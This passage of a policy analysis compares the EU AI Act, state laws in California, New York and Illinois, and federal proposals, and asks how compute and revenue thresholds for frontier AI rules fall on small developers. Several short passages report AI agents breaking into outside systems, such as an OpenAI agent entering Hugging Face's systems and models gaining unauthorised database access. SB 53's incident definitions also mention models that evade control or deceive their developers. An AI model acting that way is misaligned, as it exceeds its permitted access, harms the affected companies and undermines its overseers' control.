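ACT's *What European Startups and SMEs Should Know* (2026) complains about this. ACT, a trade group for small technology firms, wanted parallel relief from the general-purpose rules and more practical templates, and got neither in the form it asked for. Its members have an interest in lighter rules, so its disappointment is not a reliable measure of what the rules cost. But it is right about the law, which gives a company that trains a modest general-purpose model the same duties as one that trains a model fifty times larger but still below 10^25.

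Fines are a clearer disadvantage for smaller providers. The law firm CMS explains that the Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose AI models up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is *higher*. For the Act's other main fines, small and medium-sized firms face whichever limit is *lower*, but that concession is in Article 99 and does not apply to the fines for general-purpose models, which are in Article 101.

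Under the small-firm rule, a developer with a turnover of €5 million would face a maximum fine of €150,000, or 3% of its turnover. As a model provider, it faces a maximum of €15 million, or three years' turnover. The percentage exceeds the fixed sum only above a turnover of €500 million, so every smaller provider faces the same €15 million maximum. The Commission can impose far less and is unlikely to bankrupt a startup over a missing summary, but the startup's lawyers and investors will still notice the maximum.

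### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until 2 August 2026. For that year only, the AI Office promised to treat signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment in the code as acting in good faith, and to work with them. Providers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

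When supervision started, the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. A Commission official told Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the AI Office intended to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with providers. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small European technology companies, criticised Europe's silence after an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Alliance wanted the authorities to be firmer with large developers, whereas ACT wanted lighter duties for its own members. Both positions make sense, because a small company can develop a small model and also be a customer or victim of a large one.

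The Commission sent its first formal requests for information within the month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. One set concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission has not named the recipients, but its executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models.

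The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not joined the AI Office's informal talks. That is more than have signed the code. Some of them are probably small, because the duty to publish a summary begins at the lower line and applies to open-source models too, but Mondaq does not break them down by size. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself.

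These requests are the best evidence so far that the European rules reach smaller developers than the American one did. In its first month of enforcement, the AI Office wrote to at least twice as many companies as Commerce had expected to report. The letters concerned a duty that a developer can incur with $139,000 of chips. A letter is not a heavy burden, however, and there is no evidence yet that the rules have made small developers train less or leave Europe.

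### Whether a firm can really refuse

A firm with a model above the 10^25 line can choose whether to sign the code, but either way it must evaluate the model, manage its risks, report incidents and secure its systems, and the Commission will judge whether it has done enough. Unlike the code, most pledges by American AI companies have no comparable legal duty behind them.

The code may also be becoming the standard for firms that reject it. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents general-purpose providers, infers from the August requests that the AI Office expects a provider either to have signed or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". The Act itself is looser and requires only adequate means of meeting the legal duties. If Mätzler is right, a firm such as Meta can decline to sign but will have to show that it does roughly what the code recommends. This is one practitioner's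 reading of the first round of requests, and the Commission has not yet tested it in a published decision against a non-signer.

Firms with more money can more easily refuse to sign the voluntary code. Meta can pay lawyers and engineers to design its own compliance methods and defend them to the Commission. Mistral, which is also above the threshold but has far less money, has more reason to follow the code, which the Commission has already approved.

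The same reasoning makes the code useful to small providers below 10^25. A company with a dozen staff that trains a model with 10^24 operations needs documentation, a copyright policy and a training summary whether or not it signs the code. The code gives it a ready-made form and a set of copyright practices, which should cost less than writing its own and persuading the Commission to accept them. In return, the company makes public commitments, and the AI Office can check whether it keeps them and ask it for regular reports. This looks like a reasonable bargain for most such firms, because the fixed cost comes mainly from the Act and the code probably reduces it.

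An open-source developer gains less from signing, since the Act already exempts it from the documentation that the Transparency chapter covers. A firm that only fine-tunes other people's models gets almost no legal benefit, because it usually has no provider duties to show compliance with. It might still sign to reassure a customer. If customers began to require signing, the code would extend to developers the Act deliberately left out.

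## The California, New York and Illinois laws: compute plus revenue

California, New York and Illinois have tried to spare small developers by adding a revenue test to the compute threshold. A developer owes the heaviest duties only if it trains a model with more than 10^26 operations and takes in more than $500 million a year. California adopted this combination first, after its governor vetoed a bill with a different financial test.

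### SB 1047 and the reasons for its veto

Senate Bill 1047, which California's legislature passed in August 2024, covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Under the assumptions used earlier, a run of that size costs about $139 million, so the cost test would have excluded it only if an H100 rented for less than $1.44 an hour. Below that price, a developer would have needed a larger run before SB 1047 applied, so cheaper chips would not have brought smaller firms under the law.

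Covered developers would have had to build in a way to shut their models down completely, hire outside auditors and report safety incidents within 72 hours. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), critics also objected to new liability for harm caused by AI and to rules requiring cloud companies to verify their customers' identities. These identity checks count as compute governance proper because they applied to the sale of computing power.

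Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he mentioned the danger of holding back innovation, but his main objection was that a law aimed only at the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also criticised the bill for ignoring where and how people use a model, so that a large model would face strict rules even when it did something trivial.

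The revenue test in the later laws addresses the complaint about burden that startups and their investors made during the fight over SB 1047. It does not follow naturally from either of the other two objections, since a developer's sales do not show how people use its model, and exempting developers with low sales narrows a law's reach further.

After the veto, Newsom convened the expert group that wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener, who had also written SB 1047, presented a rewritten SB 53 as an application of the group's advice (press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto. According to LexBlog, the provisions SB 53 left out include the shutdown duty, the testing and audit rules and the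 72-hour deadline.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. AGORA's full text, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share its controlling owner.

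Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model helps with weapons of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without real human oversight, or evades control.

Every frontier developer must:

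- publish a short transparency report with each new frontier model, giving its release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions and a way to contact the developer;
- report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if somebody faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury;
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk;
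- refrain from silencing or punishing safety staff who report serious dangers, and tell those staff their rights.

A large frontier developer must also:

- write, publish and follow a safety framework on ten topics, including how it identifies dangerous capabilities, uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased model weights and manages risks from its own internal use of its models;
- review the framework every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days;
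- add summaries of its risk assessments to each transparency report;
- send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, normally every three months;
- avoid misleading statements about whether it follows its framework;
- run an anonymous internal channel for safety concerns.

Safety frameworks began as voluntary company pledges, but under SB 53 the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation when a large developer breaks its own framework. That makes precise promises riskier than vague ones, because a promise only to consider suitable safeguards is hard to violate.

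The civil penalties apply only to large developers. A company with $400 million in revenue that never published a transparency report would break the law but face no fine under it. An employee who faced retaliation could still sue, and a prosecutor might try California's general law against unlawful business practices. Press accounts often describe these state laws as covering only companies above $500 million. Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* does so for New York. These accounts overlook the duties of smaller developers, but they are nearly right about which companies risk state enforcement.

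California's legislators addressed both complaints in the law's opening findings. They wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but accepted that those companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and that the state might then need another law.

Small firms that adapt other companies' models seem to fall outside these laws. A frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations, so a startup that uses 10^24 operations to fine-tune a very large open model should not qualify. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) interprets New York's nearly identical wording as excluding companies that only use, host or build applications on others' models. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) is more cautious and advises companies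 that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether they are covered. A firm modifying a model trained with 10^26 operations becomes a provider under the EU's one-third rule after spending about $46 million on chips. If the lenient reading is right, it would become a frontier developer in California only after spending about $139 million.

SB 53 also provides for CalCompute, a public cloud that would give researchers and others access to computing power. This is also compute governance in the strict sense, and small developers could benefit from it. But that part of the law takes effect only if legislators fund it, and the first step is a plan due by 1 January 2027.

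### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a stricter law. In the version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, a model counted as a frontier model if it exceeded both 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute costs. Models trained on a frontier model's outputs (knowledge distillation) also counted. The main duties applied to developers that had spent more than $5 million on a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total.

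Hochul signed the act on condition that legislators amend it, and the amendments became law on 27 March 2026. According to Cooley's comparison, they replaced the dollar tests with California's $500 million revenue test. They also removed the distillation clause, the requirement for an annual outside audit, and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Andrews attributes the weaker text to pressure from the technology industry.

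The distillation clause partly addressed the complaint about reach. A distilled model can acquire much of a larger model's ability with a small fraction of the compute, so a threshold of 10^26 misses this kind of model. The clause would not have burdened many small firms, since the main duties still applied only above $100 million in total spending.

New York kept some provisions of its own, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Its law requires large developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic in their frameworks, whereas California requires them only to describe how they "approach" it (New York State Senate, 2026). New York also exempts academic research at its accredited universities.

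Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. It is the first state law to require outside audits of frontier developers, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The table compares the three laws, and its Illinois entries are based on the enacted text in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

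| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of main duties for large developers | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 (registration from January 2027) |
| Deadline for reporting most incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit of large developers | None | None | Every year |
| Registration of large developers | None | Every two years, with a fee | Every year, with a fee |
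| Maximum penalty, large developers only | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Protection for whistleblowers in the same law | Yes | No | Yes |

Under the Illinois law, an auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no notes. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The auditor checks compliance with the law, mainly whether the developer has a framework and follows it, and does not have to decide whether the model is safe.

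California and New York both considered audits and dropped them. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier draft of SB 53 delayed them until 2030 so that enough auditors could enter the market. During the New York debate, the trade association CCIA objected that mandatory audits would add inflexible costs without making anyone safer. It also pointed out that the European code lets some developers rely on internal assessments. The cost objection is weak for firms of this size. Even if an audit cost $5 million, a developer just above the $500 million revenue line would pay about 1% of its revenue, and most large frontier developers earn far more.

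The fee is also unlikely to be ruinous, but neither statute defines what each developer's "pro rata" share is proportional to. Equal shares would burden the poorest firm in this small group most.

The Illinois audit may have effects well outside Illinois. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the three laws as the basis for a national standard. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier companies to follow the strictest common standard wherever they are. Congress could still override all three laws.

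### Which developers fall in each tier

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that the law covers only a handful of companies. Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names Anthropic and OpenAI as large developers under the Illinois law. Google, Meta and xAI very probably are too. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia easily pass the revenue test, so their coverage depends on whether they have trained a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations.

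xAI is a good example of why the laws count affiliates. When it released Grok-3 in February 2025, it had little revenue of its own, but Elon Musk controlled both xAI and the social network X, whose revenue was in the billions. Under SB 53's definition, xAI would have been a large developer from the start. An investor with a minority stake and no control is different, because its revenue does not count. A laboratory could therefore take billions from a cloud company and remain in the lower tier.

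The lower tier may be almost empty. It covers companies that can pay for a training run of more than 10^26 operations, which costs at least $93 million at the lowest price in the earlier table, but have less than $500 million in revenue. Safe Superintelligence, which had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling a product, is plausibly one of them. DeepSeek and Mistral may be too, depending on their latest revenue and whether they have trained a model that large. None of the three states has published a list of these companies.

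For now, the revenue test exempts almost no developers that the compute threshold doesn't already exempt. It should matter more as training gets cheaper and, as Epoch AI projects, models above 10^26 become common, because some of their developers will probably be companies with modest revenue. In the three states, such companies would have to publish a short report and disclose serious incidents, while in Europe they would face the full set of duties.

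Brookings reports that critics fear developers will stay just below 10^26 operations or $500 million in revenue to avoid the duties, which economists call bunching. This seems unlikely at the revenue threshold, since a company would have to turn away customers to escape a safety framework that it may already have. It is more plausible at the compute threshold, because a developer can rely on distillation or use more compute when the model answers questions, and neither adds to its training total.

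### Which measure should trigger the duties

A law could also use revenue alone instead of compute. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups, has argued for revenue thresholds. It says revenue is a better guide than training spending to whether a company can afford compliance, since a startup may have spent nearly all of its investors' money on chips and have no legal department.

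In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating the company as a whole instead of the individual model, and selecting companies by a measure such as annual spending on AI research and development. Many of the risks they worry about come from what happens inside a company, including theft of model weights, staff misconduct and the use of unreleased models. They also share the concern that training compute is becoming a worse guide to a model's ability.

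Bommasani and colleagues, the experts Newsom convened, were sceptical of general measures of company size, such as staff numbers, because a young firm with few employees can build a powerful model and a large company in another industry may hardly use AI. They preferred training compute as a starting point, combined with other evidence such as early risk tests and how widely people use a model.

Two hypothetical companies help compare these measures. One is a laboratory that has raised $3 billion from investors, has no sales, and has spent about $278 million training a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. The other is a profitable software company with $2 billion in revenue that has spent about $1.4 million training a model with 10^24 operations.

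| Trigger | Rich laboratory without revenue | Profitable firm with a modest model |
|---|---|---|
| Compute alone, above 10^26 | Covered | Not covered |
| Revenue alone, above $500 million | Not covered | Covered |
| Compute and training cost, as in SB 1047 | Covered | Not covered |
| Compute and revenue, as in the three state laws | Light duties, no civil penalty | Not covered |
| Annual spending on AI research | Covered if it spends enough | Probably not covered |

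If the purpose is to prevent catastrophes, a test based on revenue alone misclassifies both companies. Revenue is also a doubtful measure of who can afford compliance. The laboratory has $3 billion in the bank, whereas a supermarket chain with $600 million in sales and a 2% profit margin makes $12 million a year. Andreessen Horowitz has an interest in the matter too, since it was an early investor in Safe Superintelligence, the sort of company a revenue test exempts.

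Because the states set a compute threshold as well as a revenue one, a software company or supermarket has no duties unless it trains an enormous model. But a well-funded laboratory with revenue below the threshold owes no safety framework or risk assessments, and an attorney general cannot fine it for hiding an incident. New York's original spending test would have put such a laboratory in the strict tier. The revenue test spares small developers these duties, as legislators intended, but it also spares well-funded ones whose models may be just as dangerous.

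The revenue test can also lag behind events, because it uses revenue from the previous calendar year. A laboratory that launched a very popular product in February would stay in the lower tier until the following January.

A spending test handles the laboratory better, but outsiders cannot easily check what a private company spends on AI research, and companies could argue about what to include. The test might also cover a business that spent heavily on ranking advertisements but had never trained a general-purpose model. Legislators could avoid this by keeping 10^26 operations as the entry condition and counting a developer as large if either its revenue or its AI spending was high. That would close the gap without affecting any firm that a small-business advocate would consider small.

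The duties in the state laws already follow much of Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach. A large developer's framework must cover security, internal governance and the internal use of models, which are all features of the company. The laws use the model to determine whether a developer is covered, and the company's revenue to determine how extensive its duties are.

### The first year of SB 53

Little is known about how well developers have complied. The first anonymised summary of incidents from California's Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general's first report on whistleblowers are both due from 1 January 2027. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead*, an undated guide for company lawyers, noted that the Office of Emergency Services had not yet released its official reporting system and was accepting reports through an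 interim contact.

Outsiders can use the public documents to do some checking, which was impossible under the 2023 federal order. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied it. The two disagreed over whether the framework required those safeguards for any model with high cyberattack ability or only for one that could also act independently for long periods. The case shows how much a large developer's legal duty depends on wording that the developer chose itself.

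AEI is a generally free-market think tank, but in its comparison of the three laws, *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey considers mandatory transparency the right place to start. He argues that AI changes too quickly for detailed rules to keep up, and that a transparency law at least holds developers to their safety commitments.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) also supports the approach but lists which companies to cover among the choices that California still has to make. It adds that models have now found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Many such events would not trigger a mandatory report under SB 53, because its definition of a critical safety incident generally requires death, injury or catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its own developer in a way that materially raises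 the risk of catastrophe. A model that broke into a database and hurt nobody would usually fall outside that definition, however large its developer.

California's Department of Technology must also recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. Under the law, the department must prefer tests that a developer can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. Revenue meets the first condition, since a company knows last year's sales, but outsiders can't inspect a private laboratory's accounts any more easily than its training logs. Only the legislature can adopt any changes.

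From January 2027, New York and Illinois will each publish and maintain a list of registered large frontier developers, which should make the names of the firms in the upper tier public.

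## The 2026 federal bills and the dispute over startups

Congress may replace much of the California, New York and Illinois laws before their effects are known. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. By early December Congress had passed no such law, but two proposals were circulating. One is the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill. The other comes from Anthropic, which published a policy framework in June and later showed congressional offices a draft bill based on it.

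The House bill and Anthropic's framework both combine training compute with a financial test. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to President Trump, says that Anthropic's draft would still subject startups to rules meant for large companies. Whether he is right depends on whether the draft kept the financial test, and on how soon small firms will reach a compute threshold that legislators set today.

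### From the Great American AI Act to FRONTIER

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, began with a discussion draft of a much wider bill, the Great American AI Act. The draft used the states' threshold of 10^26 operations, but FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that it also added a revenue test to the basic definition of a frontier developer, which the states base on compute alone. A laboratory with billions from investors but no revenue could therefore have trained a frontier model without any obligations under the draft. The online commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* criticises this gap.

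In July 2026 the two representatives introduced the part on frontier developers as a separate bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers, all of which start at the same compute threshold.

| Tier | Training compute | Money test over the past 36 months | Main duties added |
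|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Above 10^26 | None | Transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model, and reports of critical safety incidents |
| Large | Above 10^26 | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Published safety framework, yearly outside audit, registration, and reports of catastrophic risk, including from internal use |
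| Very large | Above 10^26 | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside body |

A developer in a higher tier also has the duties of the lower tiers. *Congress moves at tech pace* counts roughly five very large developers.

The yearly auditor checks whether a developer follows its own framework, much as in Illinois. In the top tier, a licensed outside body, which the bill calls an independent verification organization, judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If it concludes that a catastrophe is imminent, it has 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office.

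The Secretary could then suspend the development, release or internal use of the model. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. This power would cover every frontier developer, including those in the lowest tier. An order that stopped a training run would be compute governance in the strict sense, although a finding of danger, not the size of the run, would trigger it.

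The money tests are unusual in two ways. Developers count spending whether they record it as an expense or a long-term asset, so they can't lower the total through bookkeeping. They also recalculate both sums on the first day of every month, so a company whose sales took off could move up within weeks instead of at the start of the next calendar year, as in California. Once the federal law had been in force for a year, the company would have 90 days after moving up to publish a framework and hire an auditor.

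The second tier's revenue threshold is also very low. Fifty million dollars over three years is less than $17 million a year, about a thirtieth of California's threshold, so the spending condition mostly determines which developers fall into the tier. FRONTIER would treat a laboratory with $100 million in yearly revenue, $400 million in yearly AI spending and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations as large, and would require a framework and an audit. California would require only the light duties.

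The bill counts affiliates' money together with a developer's own, but it defines an affiliate as a company connected "through an intermediary". Read literally, that could exclude a parent company that owns a laboratory directly. This looks like a drafting error, since California's definition covers such a parent, but a large group could avoid an audit if nobody corrects it.

The bill sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, and up to $10 million a day for defying an emergency order. The three states limit their civil penalties to large developers, but the summary from Rep. Trahan's office doesn't limit the $1 million penalty that way. A company in the lowest tier could therefore face a ruinous fine for failing to file the little paperwork it owes. The bill would also stop states from imposing their own duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting,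 and the summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets.

### Anthropic's framework

The framework Anthropic (2026) published in June has a single tier. It covers developers whose models took more than 10^25 operations to train, provided that they also pass one of two money tests: annual AI revenue above $500 million, or an annual research and development budget for AI above $1 billion. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* repeats these figures and adds that the rules should apply "only" to such companies.

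Covered developers would have to:

- publish and follow a safety framework, and certify every year that they have done so;
- publish a risk report at least every six months, and a further report on any markedly more capable model they release;
- hire an independent evaluator, who would publish a review of the latest risk report;
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days;
- protect their models, chips and internal systems against outsiders and their own staff.

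The compute threshold is one-tenth of FRONTIER's, but it adds few firms because developers between 10^25 and 10^26 operations must also meet a revenue or spending test to be covered. A software company with $2 billion in AI revenue and a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would be covered, while a startup with the same model and $20 million in revenue would be covered only if it spent $1 billion a year.

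The framework is more lenient than the House bill for medium-sized rivals. A company trying to smother its smaller competitors would have chosen different thresholds. For example, a competitor that earns $300 million a year, spends $800 million on AI and trains above 10^26 would owe nothing under Anthropic's proposal but would be a large developer under FRONTIER. Anthropic itself is far above the line. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) cited a report in August that its revenue was running at $65 billion a year.

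### Sacks's objection and the replies

Sacks has accused Anthropic of regulatory capture for more than a year. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reported his claim that the company was mainly responsible for a state "regulatory frenzy" that harmed startups. Sacks made the charge more specific on 17 October 2026, after Politico had revealed Anthropic's draft bill, in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He accepted that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but asked whether 10^25 operations was still the frontier and predicted that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

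Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed compulsory risk assessments, audits, evaluators inside laboratories, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help build the next. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, Sacks said that the leading models take about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI leaders beg*, quote his argument that these are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and do not suit "the long tail of small custom models" that businesses use.

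It is easy to accept that fixed compliance costs burden small firms more. If compliance cost $5 million a year, a firm with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.025% of it and a firm with $40 million would spend 12.5%. Kahn, who defends regulation, accepts that restaurant chains probably find the rules easier to follow than family businesses do. He replies that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants and that the public is better off with food safety rules. His comparison concedes too much to Sacks, because a small AI developer might be exempt from regulation, whereas a sandwich shop must follow hygiene rules.

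Amodei made this reply himself in August, Kahn reports. He said that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow down frontier companies and help smaller competitors, and that many of the rules it has supported exempt firms below a revenue or training-cost threshold, or apply only to cutting-edge models. His reply answers the general charge well and fits the June framework, but he gave it two months before the draft leaked.

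In October, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, gave a more direct response, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in his newsletter, thezvi. Cimino addressed four criticisms of the draft: that it overrode too much state law, made dangerous models too hard to block, set too high a bar for harm, and ignored the summer's security incidents. All four came from people who wanted a stronger bill, and none was about the compute threshold or startups. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, likewise attributes the promised revision to pressure from safety advocates.

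### Four invented developers

Four hypothetical companies illustrate whom each rule would cover. The dollar cost of each run again assumes $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation.

- Developer A earns $20 billion a year, spends $15 billion on AI and has trained a model with 10^27 operations, for about $1.4 billion.
- Developer B has no revenue, spends $2 billion a year and has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, for about $417 million.
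- Developer C earns $40 million a year, spends less than $100 million and has trained a model with 2 × 10^25 operations, for about $28 million.
- Developer D has used 10^23 operations, or about $139,000 of chips, to adapt an open model that took another company 10^25.

The table assumes that all four offer general-purpose models in Europe and in the two states, and that New York's main duties have begun.

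| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | All duties, including systemic risk | All duties, including systemic risk | All duties, including systemic risk | None |
| California's SB 53 | Heavy duties | Light duties, no civil penalty | None | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | Heavy duties | Light duties, no civil penalty | None | None |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Top tier | Lowest tier | None | None |
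| Anthropic's framework (proposal) | All duties | All duties | None | None |

Developer C is the sort of startup that Sacks describes, and the only rule in the table that covers it is the EU's, which is already law. That rule has no money test, so C has the same systemic-risk duties as Google unless it can rebut the presumption. Anthropic took its compute threshold from the EU, but its money test exempts C.

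Under the House bill, B would not count as a large developer. It would spend about $6 billion over three years, six times the spending condition, but it has no revenue and so fails the revenue condition. The bill therefore only partly closes the old loophole, which *Congress moves at tech pace* treats as fixed. B would now have to produce transparency and incident reports, but not a safety framework or an audit. It would become a large developer once its sales of any kind passed $50 million, which could happen within months for a famous laboratory. Until then, it could keep training models and using them internally, the activities that a safety framework is supposed to control.

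Anthropic's proposal avoids this by letting a developer qualify on either revenue or spending. Changing "and" to "or" in FRONTIER would be a mistake, because the $50 million revenue condition would cover modest companies as soon as training became cheap enough for them to pass 10^26. Dropping the revenue condition and keeping the $1 billion spending condition would cover B but still leave out firms like C.

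Developer D appears to fall outside the rules everywhere, but that might change if the open model it adapted had taken 2 × 10^26 operations to train. FRONTIER counts both the original run and any later fine-tuning toward a model's compute, so D's version would be a frontier model. It is less clear whether D would be a frontier developer. California's definition covers only developers that have themselves used more than 10^26 operations. FRONTIER's covers an entity that has "trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model using that much computing power, and a lawyer could argue that fine-tuning is training.

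The more natural reading is that D isn't covered, because it used only 10^23 operations. If a court disagreed, a firm with $139,000 of chips could owe a transparency report for each new model it adapted and released, and face daily fines for omitting one. Sacks's worry about small custom models has some basis in the House bill, whose lowest tier has no money test. Copying California's wording would remove that basis.

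### Whether the leaked draft keeps the money test

Sacks was attacking the draft, not the June framework. In CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, an Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represents the framework's proposals, and Cimino called it a translation of those ideas into legislative language. According to thezvi, Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act, disliked the draft but thought it closely matched the framework. The draft therefore probably kept the framework's money test.

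The available summaries don't establish whether the draft bill includes a financial test. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, attributes the $500 million and $1 billion figures to the framework and doesn't mention whether the draft repeats them. 24/7 Wall St. describes the draft as classifying models above 10^25 operations as frontier systems and mentions no financial test, but it was summarising Sacks.

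If Anthropic's draft includes the test, Sacks is wrong about startups like C, at least for now. If it doesn't, he is right, and C would have to provide a safety framework and regular reports and hire an outside evaluator, on the same terms as a company five hundred times its size. Anthropic has promised to revise the text either way, so the definition of a covered developer is worth checking in the next version.

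The draft may also differ from the framework on how the coverage criteria are updated, which bears on Sacks's word "eventually". The framework called for a government agency to review the criteria at least once a year. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, whom thezvi quotes, described the rulemaking power as "very strong in FRONTIER, almost nonexistent in Anthropic's bill". If the bill gives no agency the power to change the thresholds, only Congress could change them after it passed.

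Safety advocates had the opposite worry, that the draft was too weak. Ketan Ramakrishnan, who had argued for regulating whole companies instead of models, called it "astonishingly bad". Nathan Calvin objected that it would leave the public less protected than existing law, partly because it would stop states from suspending dangerous models. Critics therefore accused Anthropic of writing a bill that was too broad for startups and too weak on Anthropic itself. Both criticisms could be true, but lighter duties on the largest developers would also reduce the burden on any small firm the bill covered.

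### How a fixed threshold reaches smaller firms

A compute threshold is fixed, but the cost of crossing it falls over time. If a dollar buys 30% more operations each year, then after *t* years a training run of fixed size will cost today's cost divided by 1.3^*t*.

| Training run | Today | In 5 years | In 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | $14 million | $3.7 million | $1.0 million |
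| 10^26 operations | $139 million | $37 million | $10 million |

At this rate, in just under nine years a run of 10^26 operations would cost what a run of 10^25 costs now. Rental prices don't fall smoothly, and late 2026 is evidence against assuming that they do, since H100s were renting for more than the $2 used here. But there is little doubt that prices will fall over a decade.

Epoch AI's median projection is that more than 200 models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2030. If developers averaged slightly under three models each, as they do on Epoch's list of models above 10^25, that would mean about 70 developers. This estimate is probably too high, because the largest laboratories release new versions more often than they used to, but it is still several times the number of companies that Commerce expected its 2024 rule to reach.

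In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning separately forecast a 90% chance that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and that between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26. Epoch AI projects roughly 100 models above the higher threshold by that date, which is within their range.

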